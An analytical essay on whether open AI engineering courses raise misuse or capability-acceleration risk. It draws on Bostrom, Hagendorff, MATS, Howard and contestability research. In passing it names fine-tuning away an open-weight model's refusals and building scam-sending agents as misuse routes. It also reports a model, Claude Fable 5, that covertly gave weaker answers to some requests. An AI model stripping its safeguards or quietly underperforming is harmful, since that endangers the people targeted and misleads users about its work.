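# Does teaching AI engineering to a wide audience raise the risk of misuse or speed up AI progress?

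## What AI courses teach and how teaching could do harm

AI engineering skills are the general ability to train, adapt, test and deploy AI models. Millions of people now study them outside universities, in free or low-cost online courses. In 2011, more than 100,000 students enrolled in an early example, a machine learning course that the computer scientist Andrew Ng taught online from Stanford. More than seven million people have since learned about AI through Ng's courses, according to the *Courses* page on his website.

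People disagree about whether teaching AI engineering to a wide audience is good. Some fear that it gives dangerous skills to people who mean harm, or adds workers to an AI race they would like to slow. Others think it spreads power beyond a handful of companies and trains the people who make AI safe. Both views rely on claims about what students can do after a course that they couldn't do before, which depends a good deal on what the course contains.

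### A typical syllabus

Programming comes first, nearly always in the language Python. The teaching organisation fast.ai, which Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas founded, expects a year of coding experience and high-school mathematics, according to Howard's course page, *Practical Deep Learning*. The entry requirements that Karpathy, in *zero to hero*, sets for a free series of video lectures are much the same: solid Python and a vague memory of calculus. (Andrej Karpathy was an early researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.)

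The student then trains a small neural network. A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one, the student feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the output was. A method called backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Each parameter *w* takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

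*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After many thousands of these steps, the network gets good at the task. Karpathy spends his first lecture, nearly two and a half hours, on this idea, and in a later lecture he works through the calculation by hand, without the software that normally does it. Howard teaches in the opposite order, so fast.ai students build and deploy a working model by the end of the second lesson and write the training loop themselves only later.

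The course then turns to a small language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Karpathy begins with a model that looks at one character and guesses the next. The loss for each guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct character, so the loss is zero if that probability was 100% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. In the following lectures, the student replaces this model with a small GPT, the type of network ChatGPT uses, and writes the tokenizer, which cuts text into the chunks a model processes. The eight lectures take about fourteen and a half hours to watch, and much longer if the student writes the code along with them.

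Training a language model from scratch is mostly an exercise. For practical work, engineers usually start with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and change, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. The training loop is the same as the one described above, but the parameters start from useful values instead of random ones, so the engineer needs far less data and computing. At fast.ai, students use a library of ready-made language models to build one that detects similar concepts in patent applications. The documentation hosted by Mintlify for nanochat, Karpathy's free teaching code, describes a fine-tuning stage in which the model learns patterns of conversation and tool use, followed by an optional round of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

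Many newer courses teach students to build agents rather than train models. An agent is a model running in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as searching the web or running a piece of code. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next request. Students write the instructions, connect the tools and deal with failures. Ng's company DeepLearning.AI lists agents on its *For Business* page among the fundamentals it teaches, alongside prompting, retrieval (fetching documents for a model to use) and evaluations.

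These courses teach evaluation, or testing, throughout. In the simplest form, students hold back some data during training and check the model on it, since a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them. Language models are more often tested on sets of questions, such as school mathematics problems. The same lesson teaches a skill that safety researchers need to find out whether a model behaves dangerously and that product teams need to find out whether a new model beats the old one.

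### What the courses leave out

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, follow roughly the same steps as the syllabus above, but at a larger scale. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, a frontier language model at the time, for about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score with nanochat in about three hours for roughly $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). A later version of his *nanochat* guide lowers the cost to $48, an amount a student could afford.

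The frontier has moved, though. An earlier version of the *nanochat* guide describes a larger model with 1.9 billion parameters, which took about 33 hours and $800 to train, and Karpathy concedes there that it "falls dramatically short" of models like GPT-5. The documentation compares the cheaper, GPT-2-grade model to a kindergartener. Summify's *Stanford CS336 Language Modeling from Scratch*, a machine-made digest of a university lecture, puts the cost of training GPT-4, a 2023 model, at more than $100 million, or at least 125,000 times Karpathy's $800. The digest is a weak source for an exact figure, but the gap would still be very large if the figure were off by several times.

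Money is only part of what is missing. Labs keep much of their data and many of their methods private, so outside teachers cannot include them in a course. The lecture in question opened CS336, one of the more advanced AI courses taught publicly, in which Stanford students go through every stage of making a language model, from collecting and cleaning data to evaluation before deployment. But according to Summify, the lecturer warned that lessons from small models may not transfer to frontier ones, because some behaviours emerge only at scale. Texts also do not fully convey tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and from working with experts. Knowing how to rescue a failing training run across thousands of chips is presumably an example.

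The courses could still do harm even though they stop short of the frontier. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model does not need $100 million, because the model's developer has already paid for the expensive initial training. Someone who builds an agent can rent a far stronger model than any student could train. A graduate who joins a frontier lab will learn the missing methods on the job.

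### Literacy courses, open courses and selective programmes

The term "AI course" covers very different kinds of teaching. The most basic are short literacy courses, which teach people how to use AI and when to distrust it. On 24 March 2026, the US Department of Labor launched "Make America AI-Ready", a free course delivered by text message that takes ten minutes a day for seven days. It covers what AI is, what it can do, how to write instructions for it, how to check its answers and how to use it responsibly, but not how to train a model. The daily challenges include a drawing game and a music generator. In *Make America AI Ready*, Princeton's Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues praised the course's emphasis on verification but noted that its only technical explanation is that AI finds patterns and makes predictions.

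The Labor Department's course may well create AI users. The head of Arist, the company that delivers it, said early data showed that it "very, very meaningfully increases AI usage", according to KIOS's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026), an NPR report. It is unclear how many people have taken the course. The department's launch announcement gave no enrolment figure, and a week or so later officials spoke of positive feedback, again without a number, in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL's AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout*. AI training in schools is better documented. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) reported that Utah trained more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of its public school teachers. That training starts with how AI works, its biases and its tendency to make things up.

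Most of the argument is about open engineering courses, which anyone can take with no check on who they are or why they want to learn. The fast.ai course has nine lessons of about 90 minutes each and comes with free computing. Howard (2022) announced the current edition in July 2022 in *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2022*. By then, hundreds of thousands of students had taken fast.ai courses, and the videos had passed six million views. The course page still gives these figures, which are now more than four years old.

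More than 1.2 million learners enrolled in DeepLearning.AI's courses in 2025, according to the company's year-end message, *Thank You for Learning With Us This Year* (2025). The all-time total is less certain. Ng's own website lists more than seven million learners, while Ng's courses have trained over ten million people according to the company's page for business customers. The two figures may count different things, and neither page gives a method.

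These numbers count enrolments, not completions, so a learner who watched one video and left may count the same as one who finished. The five most popular courses in 2025 covered prompt writing for developers (more than 300,000 learners), Python for beginners, agents (two courses) and "vibe coding", in which an AI tool writes the code. DeepLearning.AI also launched a certificate that year in PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, but it was not among the top five. The number of people who come away able to train and adapt models is surely a good deal smaller than 1.2 million a year, but it can't be worked out from the published totals.

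Karpathy's lectures are also among the open courses. In May 2026 he paused his education work, which he intends to resume, to join the team that does the initial training of models at Anthropic, a frontier lab, according to The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI*.

Selective programmes, such as MATS and ARENA, usually choose students for their interest in AI safety. ARENA's organisers look for people likely to pursue safety rather than general AI development, because the skills they teach are useful for both.

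Universities have been losing computing students while online courses have drawn these crowds. *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, reported that enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges in autumn 2026, by 12.3% at two-year colleges and by 10.4% among graduate students. The estimates draw on 46% of reporting institutions, and final figures are due in January, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master's dips 3.7%* (2026). Rembert reported for Bloomberg, in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, that enrolment fell over two years by 18.4% among undergraduates and by 27.1% among graduate students.

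The National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) counts about 606,000 computing undergraduates at four-year colleges in autumn 2025. A 12.4% fall from that number is roughly 75,000 people. That loss isn't directly comparable with DeepLearning.AI's 1.2 million, because a degree takes years and some of DeepLearning.AI's courses take an hour. There is also little sign that students are leaving college for online courses; Rembert points instead to the disappearance of entry-level coding jobs. Still, the figures are some evidence against the idea that the supply of trained people only ever grows.

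### Two routes to harm

Teaching could do harm in two ways. One is misuse, the deliberate use of AI to harm others. For example, a fraudster could take a course on agents and build one that writes and sends thousands of personalized scam messages, or someone could learn fine-tuning and use it to remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The course bears some responsibility only if the student wanted to do harm and was held back by the lack of a skill that the course taught. If the fraudster lacked stolen bank details rather than programming ability, the course made little difference.

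Teaching could also do harm without anyone intending it, through capability acceleration, which means bringing about more powerful AI systems sooner than they would otherwise have come. A student might take an open course, get a job at a frontier lab and do capabilities work, meaning work whose main result is more powerful AI. If powerful systems then arrive a little earlier, society has a little less time to prepare for them. This path certainly exists, since Howard's course page advertises alumni who went on to jobs at OpenAI and Google Brain. Whether it matters depends on how much such a person adds and whether the lab would otherwise have hired someone equally good. It also depends on what other students do. Some go into safety work, whose main aim is to make AI systems reliable, controllable or harder to abuse, but most will presumably do neither and will instead build software for organizations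 such as banks and hospitals.

One student could cause most of the damage from misuse even if nearly everyone else in the course were blameless. Each student probably speeds up AI progress only a tiny amount, so the concern about acceleration is their combined effect. A literacy course adds little to either risk. It may lead people to use AI more, which brings the labs more revenue, but 70 minutes of text messages would have only a small effect.

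### The difference one course makes

By any route, the harm a course causes differs from the harm its former students do, because some of that harm might have happened without the course. Suppose a town has nine bakeries, and a tenth opens and sells 300 loaves a day. Most of its customers would otherwise have bought their bread from the other nine, so the town's total sales rise by perhaps 20 loaves a day. The counterfactual is the amount of bread the town would have bought without the tenth bakery. The marginal effect is the 20 extra loaves, the difference that one more bakery makes given all the others.

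A course's marginal effect is the difference it makes compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. A new English-language introduction to fine-tuning joins fast.ai, DeepLearning.AI, Karpathy's lectures and many free manuals, so most of its students could have learned the same things elsewhere, if perhaps more slowly. This reduces both the harm and the good that the course can do. By contrast, the first good course in a language that had none could account for nearly everything its students go on to do with what they learn. Chemistry and nuclear physics teachers faced a version of this problem long before AI courses existed.

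## The case for caution about wide teaching

People who worry about open AI courses are concerned about what happens when very large numbers of people learn the same general skills. Few of them think the typical student is dangerous. Their case rests on four claims, some easier to accept than others.

One argument for caution is that free courses make it quicker and easier to learn the skills needed to misuse AI. Without those skills, someone has to spend time learning them, pay someone who has them, or persuade a skilled friend to help, and involving other people risks exposure. A course can teach these skills without mentioning fraud, because the loop that runs a shopping agent works just as well for a scamming agent.

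Another claim is that trained people go where the jobs are, and that most of the jobs are in capabilities work. The second part is doubtful, since ordinary firms hire AI engineers too, but it is much more plausible that there are more jobs in capabilities than in safety. Ryan Kidd directs MATS, a selective programme that pairs researchers with mentors in AI safety. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) accepts as a real concern that such programmes may produce more aspiring safety researchers than there are jobs for them. Graduates who can't find a safety job still need an income, and a frontier lab may want the same skills.

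An open course also can't check learners' motives or turn away those who intend harm. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) assumes that some people will always have malign aims and will exploit whatever is technically possible. DeepLearning.AI enrolled 1.2 million learners in 2025. If one in every 100,000 had such aims, a rate invented for illustration, that would be twelve people, though some of them could have learned the same things elsewhere.

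Finally, a teacher can't take a lesson back. Hagendorff describes DeepNude, an app that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. Its developers stopped offering it shortly after release, but people could still use it through other websites. A skill is even harder to withdraw than a program. People who favor caution conclude that a teacher who wrongly withholds a course can still publish it later, but can't undo publishing one by mistake. They are right about that, but the argument applies only to material that isn't public yet, and introductions to fine-tuning already are.

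### Information hazards

The vocabulary for discussing misuse comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom observes that people generally favour spreading knowledge but accept many exceptions, such as those that protect national security, the impartiality of juries or the anonymity of patients.

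Information can be hazardous at different levels of detail. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the specific details create the risk. An idea hazard creates risk even without the details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb might be all the guidance a capable developer needs. An ordinary AI engineering course contains little dangerous data, and its main ideas have been in print for years.

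Information can still pose some risk after it is published, because of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has to search a huge number of possible methods for a good one. Anyone who points to the most potent methods shortens that search, even if all of them are already public. A conscientious instructor who adds a lecture on the worst things people could do with fine-tuning may therefore create more of an attention hazard than one who teaches the training loop and says nothing about misuse. Hagendorff likewise lists empowering malicious people as a possible side effect of educating the public about risks.

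Bostrom also describes template hazards, which arise because people copy role models, often without noticing. The idea extends to AI teachers, though he doesn't discuss them. When a well-known instructor leaves teaching for a frontier lab, as Karpathy did in 2026, some students will presumably see that as a model of a successful career.

Trying to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A teacher who deletes a popular lesson and publishes a warning about it could easily draw attention to it in the same way, so a cautious teacher would do better to leave the lesson out from the start, without announcing it.

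None of this shows that a given course is a bad idea, since even a locksmithing class creates an information hazard. Bostrom catalogued ways that true information can hurt people, but expressly did not assess how common or serious the harms are or how they compare with the benefits.

### Hagendorff's criteria applied to a course

Hagendorff uses "forbidden knowledge" to mean knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. To judge how dangerous a piece of knowledge is, he adapted five criteria from earlier frameworks for dual-use technologies, which serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The last column below shows how they apply to an ordinary course in AI engineering.

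| Criterion | Low end of the scale | High end of the scale | An ordinary engineering course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Single individuals, minor losses | Whole societies, major losses or deaths | Anywhere on the scale, depending on the student |
| Nearness of harm | People could use the knowledge only in the remote future | People have the knowledge or soon will | Near: fast.ai students deploy a model by the end of lesson two |
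| Ease of access | Known to exist, or on sale | Classified, or dependent on hardware and data that are hard to get | Very easy: often free and online |
| Skill needed | Beginners can manage, and manuals exist | Only experts can manage | Modest: about a year of coding |
| Awareness of misuse | Nobody foresaw it | It is easy to notice | Teachers can foresee misuse in general but can't tell who will do it |

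Some of the scales run in the opposite direction from the others: a "high" rating for access or skill means that the knowledge is hard to get, which lowers the risk. Read this way, the ratings for nearness, access and skill make an engineering course look worrying. But a free Python tutorial would get almost the same ratings, and hardly anyone wants to restrict Python tutorials. The size of the harm would separate a dangerous course from a harmless one, but a general skill has no definite rating on that scale.

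This is probably because Hagendorff designed the criteria for particular applications, where it is clear who could be harmed. One of his examples is software that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, which could endanger gay men and women. Another is Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players. Its developers published only pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, to avoid harming online poker. Nobody can identify the potential victims of backpropagation in the same way. Hagendorff thinks it misguided to restrict foundational research in machine learning, because the same methods serve many purposes, and considers limits reasonable only for very specific applied work. The same reasoning would justify dropping a lesson on cloning a stranger's voice while keeping the rest of the course.

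Hagendorff's paper also contains a better argument for caution. It ranks the ways of sharing a result by how much they make available, from the idea alone, through pseudocode, training data and trained models, to a ready-made product. The fewer details researchers share, the more expertise an outsider needs to reproduce the work, so holding back the code protects people only while expertise is scarce. If wide teaching makes expertise common, more people will be able to reproduce a result from pseudocode or any other partial release. A course can therefore weaken other people's precautions even if it contains nothing dangerous.

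Hagendorff also describes a trend he calls deskilling, in which ready-made software and manuals steadily reduce the knowledge that a misuser needs. By 2019, anyone could produce fake videos with a program called FakeApp, or generate text on any topic at a public website. Deskilling made Hagendorff worry about misuse, but it is also a reason to doubt that teaching adds much to the risk, because people who have such tools don't need a course.

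OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would make disinformation cheaper to produce, so it released four increasingly large versions between February and November 2019 while partner universities studied the risks. It found "minimal evidence of misuse", although Hagendorff doubted that its monitoring, which focused mainly on online communities, could have detected well-hidden projects. Karpathy's students can now train a comparable model for $48. OpenAI's caution allowed nine months for study, which may have been worthwhile, but it could not keep the capability scarce.

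### Courses as a route into capabilities work

Bostrom gives a military example of how faster progress can backfire. Suppose a country leads its enemy in weapons technology, but leaks limit that lead to about one generation. If it invents faster, both countries get more destructive weapons sooner, and its lead doesn't grow. The same could happen in AI if methods leak quickly. A country that trained more engineers to stay ahead would then cause everyone to get powerful systems sooner, without widening its lead.

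People interested in AI safety were arguing about careers in these terms by 2017. That September, *Ten new 80,000 Hours articles made for the effective altruist community* (80,000 Hours, 2017) promoted an article for people thinking of learning machine learning. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) A reader objected that the article never considered whether more people in machine learning jobs might make the world worse. The reader granted that followers of 80,000 Hours would probably be more altruistic than the average newcomer to the field, but argued that if speeding up the arrival of strong AI is bad on balance, the harm could outweigh the benefit of their better motives.

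A reply disputed that faster AI progress is harmful. It argued that a delay would let hardware and datasets accumulate, so that an AI system that escaped control would have more to work with, and would give rival nations time to catch up, making the race more dangerous. It added that even if acceleration were harmful, one more AI researcher makes a tiny difference, while one more safety researcher makes a large one because so few people do that work. This last point is a reasonable defence of career advice for people who lean towards safety work, but a much weaker defence of an open course, since presumably only a small share of its students will go into safety work.

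A later dispute concerned the 80,000 Hours job board. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, one participant complained that readers could click straight through to openings at frontier labs and join a lab unprepared. Another asked whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind worked on safety, or if the labs filled those posts with less capable or less worried people. Anyone who wants to keep safety-minded students away from the labs has to answer that question, because a lab that can't hire them may hire someone else.

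Kidd had a more specific worry about MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp that the safety organisation Redwood Research ran for people interested in AI safety. Kidd raised the possibility that programmes like it might help participants get hired as capabilities researchers when they would not otherwise have been good enough. If enough of them took such jobs, the bootcamp might speed up capabilities work by more than its benefit to safety could justify.

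Kidd had other reasons for wanting programmes to select students carefully. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, and Kidd estimated that funding from donors concerned with the long-term future was down by about 30%. Safety programmes also took time from researchers and engineers who could have helped other projects. These reasons justify selectivity in a small residential programme but hardly apply to a recorded lecture, which costs almost nothing more for each extra viewer. Only the worry about employability also applies to open courses. An open course probably makes each student less employable than a residential programme would, since a video supplies neither mentors nor contacts, but it reaches far more students.

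### The dispute over the origins of the frontier labs

Some people think the safety movement has already done this kind of damage on a much larger scale. The argument resurfaced in 2026 in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), an essay by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Bergal's team funds programmes that bring people into work on catastrophic risks, including MATS and 80,000 Hours, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal argued that capacity-building work is extremely valuable. Bergal conceded that it can also do harm, for instance by empowering people who go on to make matters worse, but judged that the benefits had substantially outweighed the harms.

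One commenter replied that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of efforts to bring people into work on existential risk. If those companies count, the commenter wrote, the efforts have probably been strongly harmful so far, but the commenter wasn't sure they should count. The link is clearest for Anthropic. According to *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, safety researchers left OpenAI to found it and billed it as an even more safety-conscious alternative. People who hold this view also point out that early safety advocates made introductions for DeepMind's founders and helped OpenAI get started.

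Another participant found the charge plausible but not obvious, and argued that, to be consistent, anyone who blames these efforts for the labs must also credit them with the wider safety movement. That includes a long public record of taking the danger seriously and a community that people now turn to for help in understanding AI. In a further reply, the writer credited a participant named Habryka with similar reasons and doubted that the efforts had sped up AI enough to matter. Without the safety movement, the writer thought, the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare. The writer also expected such programmes to speed up AI much less in future than in the past, because so much money and interest now come from elsewhere.

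The demand for consistent accounting seems right, but it isn't enough to work out the total. The total depends on whether someone else would soon have founded similar labs and on how much the safety movement has reduced the danger. Nobody in the exchange estimated either.

These labs did not grow out of an engineering course either, so the episode is weak evidence about teaching people to code. It raises more doubt about screening students by their motives, because a founder who started a lab out of sincere concern about AI would easily have passed an interview about motives. One participant in the exchange suggested looking at incentives. Some programmes mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for becoming powerful themselves, while others put people where their main incentive is to help the public understand what is happening. By that standard, an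 engineering course that advertises its graduates' jobs at OpenAI looks worse than a short literacy course, whatever its teachers intend.

One commenter questioned the line between safety and capabilities work. Some safety methods make today's models behave well but would fail on systems much cleverer than people. The commenter warned that these methods could backfire if they also speed up capabilities. In that case, a count of graduates with "safety" in their job titles would overstate the good a programme does.

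### What the cautious recommend

People who urge caution mostly want to select who is taught. Kidd suggested that bootcamps like MLAB require participants to work through AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course, before they start. Organisers could also interview applicants about their motives, and offer about 30% less pay and slightly less prestige than a technology internship, to deter people who would leave safety research afterwards. Above all, Kidd preferred selecting people who already had machine learning talent to training newcomers.

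MATS adopted much of this. According to Kidd's 2023 account, it advertised mainly by word of mouth, on forums and job boards for people interested in safety, and in the field's online chat groups. Applicants had to engage with difficult questions about AI safety and know the material in AGI Safety Fundamentals, which MLAB hadn't required. Grants were well below what the median scholar could earn as an industry intern, though above comparable academic salaries. For summer 2023, MATS widened its advertising by posting on Twitter and getting a mention on a popular YouTube and TikTok channel about AI safety. It expected somewhat weaker applicants as a result, but had not yet seen a large influx from those sources.

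Kidd's main defence against the charge that MATS adds capabilities workers was that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. His defence is convincing for the machine learning students but less so for the physicists. Kidd himself came to AI safety from a physics doctorate, after coming across the idea of near-term AI through effective altruism, according to Bergal's short biography of him.

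Teaching people who are already heading into AI may be much better than teaching newcomers, because a course can change what they work on without adding anyone to the AI workforce. Suppose a course takes 100 newcomers who would otherwise have stayed out of AI, and afterwards 20 of them do safety work and 40 do capabilities work. If it instead took 100 people already heading for capabilities work and persuaded 20 of them to switch to safety, safety work would gain the same 20 people, and capabilities work would lose 20 rather than gain 40.

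But a programme that also screens for commitment to safety will tend to pick people who were going to do safety work anyway. If all 100 students were like that, the course would add nobody to either side. It could still make them better researchers or get them started sooner, and those gains may well be large. Kidd says that MATS probably does much of its good by speeding researchers up. However, better researchers are also more useful to a frontier lab's capabilities team if they later change jobs, so even this strict screening leaves some of the original risk.

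Hardly any of these measures would work for an open course. Its organisers have no stipends to cut and could not interview a million learners. They can put safety reading in the first lesson, but uninterested students will skip it. They can also leave out particular lessons, or have students use a model on a company's servers instead of downloading one. Hagendorff discusses this last option for risky software in general, since the company can limit how people use the model and forbid some uses in its terms of service. The drawback he lists is that it concentrates power in a few organisations, which many supporters of open teaching most want to avoid.

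## The case for teaching AI engineering widely

People who favour wide teaching argue that keeping knowledge scarce concentrates power in a few firms and states, that people who understand automated decisions can contest them, and that open study helps defenders more than attackers. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of fast.ai, has set out the argument about power step by step.

### Concentrated power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) replies to a white paper on frontier AI, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. The white paper proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps require a licence to release or even develop them. Howard assumed for the sake of argument that AI would become extremely powerful. He thought that if it didn't, such rules would be a nuisance society could live with.

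The argument is that a capable model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to limit the public to a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, instead of the model itself. People inside the company that built the model can still fine-tune it, study its parameters and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else grows.

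Anyone who wants power will then want full access. A large company or a government can pay for its own training run, which Howard put at about $100 million. A criminal can steal or extort a copy, since a model is just a set of numbers. Ambitious people can work their way into the companies that own the models or the agencies that license them. So the rules fail to stop the people most likely to do harm, while everyone else is left with the restricted service. Howard thinks that such large differences in power have led to violence and subjugation in the past, and that this one might be impossible to undo.

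Howard's alternative is to trust the public. Most societies once reserved education for an elite, until Enlightenment thinkers asked what would happen if everyone got an education and the vote. He asks the same about AI. He wants the law to deal with harmful uses and leave people free to develop general tools.

Howard writes mainly about access to models, and only part of the argument applies to courses. A teacher can't guarantee that a lesson on backpropagation will be harmless, just as a developer can't guarantee that a general-purpose model will be. The point about theft doesn't carry over, because nobody can copy an engineer's skill the way they can copy a model. Probably the best form of the power argument for teaching is that rich firms and governments can still get that skill by hiring engineers or training their own staff. Limits on open courses would therefore barely slow them down,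 while people with neither money nor a university place would lose their main way into the field.

The claim that a lead reinforces itself applies poorly to teaching, because courses don't provide the chips, data and private methods behind a frontier lab's lead. A course could even widen that lead if its best graduates go to work for the lab. Knowing how to fine-tune makes an engineer less dependent on the labs only as long as somebody publishes good open-weight models. Those models are also of little use to a town council with nobody who can adapt them.

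Howard returned to the subject in a March 2026 podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Vibe Coding is a Slot Machine*. He compared AI with writing, printing and the vote, which people in power had once wanted to keep from the public. Of the risks of present-day AI, he worried most that people who rely on it may stop getting better at what they do. This concern is a more direct argument than anything in the 2023 essay for courses in which students write and test their own code, but it doesn't support courses in vibe coding.

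Three months later, Anthropic gave Howard a concrete example when it released Claude Fable 5, a model that quietly gave weaker answers to requests about frontier AI development (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. After a backlash, it apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but it kept them. Anthropic's examples of affected work, which Willison reproduced, included building systems for training large models and designing AI chips, so a student fine-tuning a small model would probably never have noticed the limits.

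Howard replied, in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted, that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else do so. He wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, stand still, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The proposal would narrow the gap between labs, but it might not slow AI down. Howard added that he wanted to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible" rather than slow it down, which will do little to reassure people who fear capability acceleration.

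Soon afterwards, the US government required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable, and Anthropic switched the model off worldwide. Andrew Ng said in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that company and government control over access gives other countries a reason to seek AI that nobody else can cut off. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *AI #175* that access returned within a few weeks. The episode is good evidence that one company or government can suddenly withdraw a leading model. A course could not have restored access to Fable, but a team that could run and adapt an open-weight model had an alternative.

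Ng's company sells AI courses, so it benefits when more people think they need AI skills. Other providers have a similar stake. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed the European Union's decision to keep a legal duty on companies to support AI literacy. Fast.ai gives its courses away, so Howard's interest is presumably reputation rather than money. The labs have the opposite interest, since restrictions hold back their rivals. These interests don't refute either side, but they do affect the evidence, because providers advertise graduates who found good jobs and have little reason to look for those who committed fraud.

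Critics on the left doubt that wider access to AI tools spreads power. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter calling for wider use of open-weight models, and more than 270 had signed by early August. Truthout's opinion article *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argued that AI could spread throughout society while a few companies still owned the strongest systems. The list of signatories supports this, since firms that dominate the industry are unlikely to campaign for something that would make them lose control of it. A course that teaches people to adapt Meta's models gives them more choice about how to use AI, but they still have no say in what Meta builds next.

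### Contesting automated decisions

Howard's essay also argues that officials who don't understand AI "have little choice but to defer to industry". The civic argument for teaching AI engineering extends this point to everyone whom an automated system judges. EU data protection law, as quoted in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), gives people a right to human intervention and to contest the decision, but they can't make much use of that right if they can't see what might be wrong with the decision.

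*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes some possible grounds for challenging an algorithm's decision. A bank might refuse a loan because the applicant lives in a neighbourhood where many people default. Or several equally well-supported models might disagree about the applicant, so that the refusal depends on which one the bank happened to pick. Anyone can understand the first complaint, but the second would rarely occur to a person who has never trained a model. A student who trains the same network twice from different random starting values will often see the two versions disagree about the same case, which is a reason to teach engineering as well as literacy.

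However, people may lack evidence about these systems more than they lack understanding. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gathered 168 legal cases in which people challenged algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers who got at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), and those who got none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 may understand the decision but still be unable to check the score.

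Eleven is a small number, and one researcher did all the coding. Stewart also says the gap almost certainly reflects selection, so it can't show that access to evidence wins cases. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could say only that it was biased. Technical knowledge helps people make specific claims, so some of the apparent benefit of evidence may be a benefit of knowledge.

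Stewart proposes a right to rerun a system with changed inputs and see whether the outcome changes. Engineering courses teach this kind of evaluation, so the right would make the skill more valuable. Challenging an outcome would still require an impartial reviewer and a real remedy, as *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) points out.

Few people who face automated decisions will take an engineering course. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that most people rely on encryption without understanding it, and that standards and expert scrutiny protect them. Similarly, in one of Stewart's cases, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law compared a hiring system's results across many applicants, showed that it filtered out those over 55, and obtained a $365,000 settlement.

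The civic argument therefore supports training enough engineers to staff regulators, courts, unions and newspapers, rather than training everybody. Open courses help because nobody knows in advance who will end up in those jobs. The EU's literacy duty does less for the people whom AI systems assess. According to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the duty covers staff and others who operate AI for a company and sets no required level of literacy.

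### Open study and defence

The argument about defence comes from computer security, where specialists learned to distrust secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military system should stay secure even if the enemy stole it. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but a designer who relies on secrecy gets a false sense of security, because the flaws are still there. If outsiders can study a system, more people look for its flaws, and a published attack teaches other designers what to avoid.

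Hall and colleagues give anonymised data as one example. Sceptics had long doubted that anonymisation protected the people in a dataset, but organisations kept publishing such data, and most took the risk seriously only after researchers identified individuals in records from companies such as AOL and Netflix. Another example is encrypted messaging, which protects both dissidents and criminals, and which security specialists overwhelmingly supported building. Hall and colleagues add that such judgements depend on context, and that computer security has no counterpart to the fear of AI endangering human survival.

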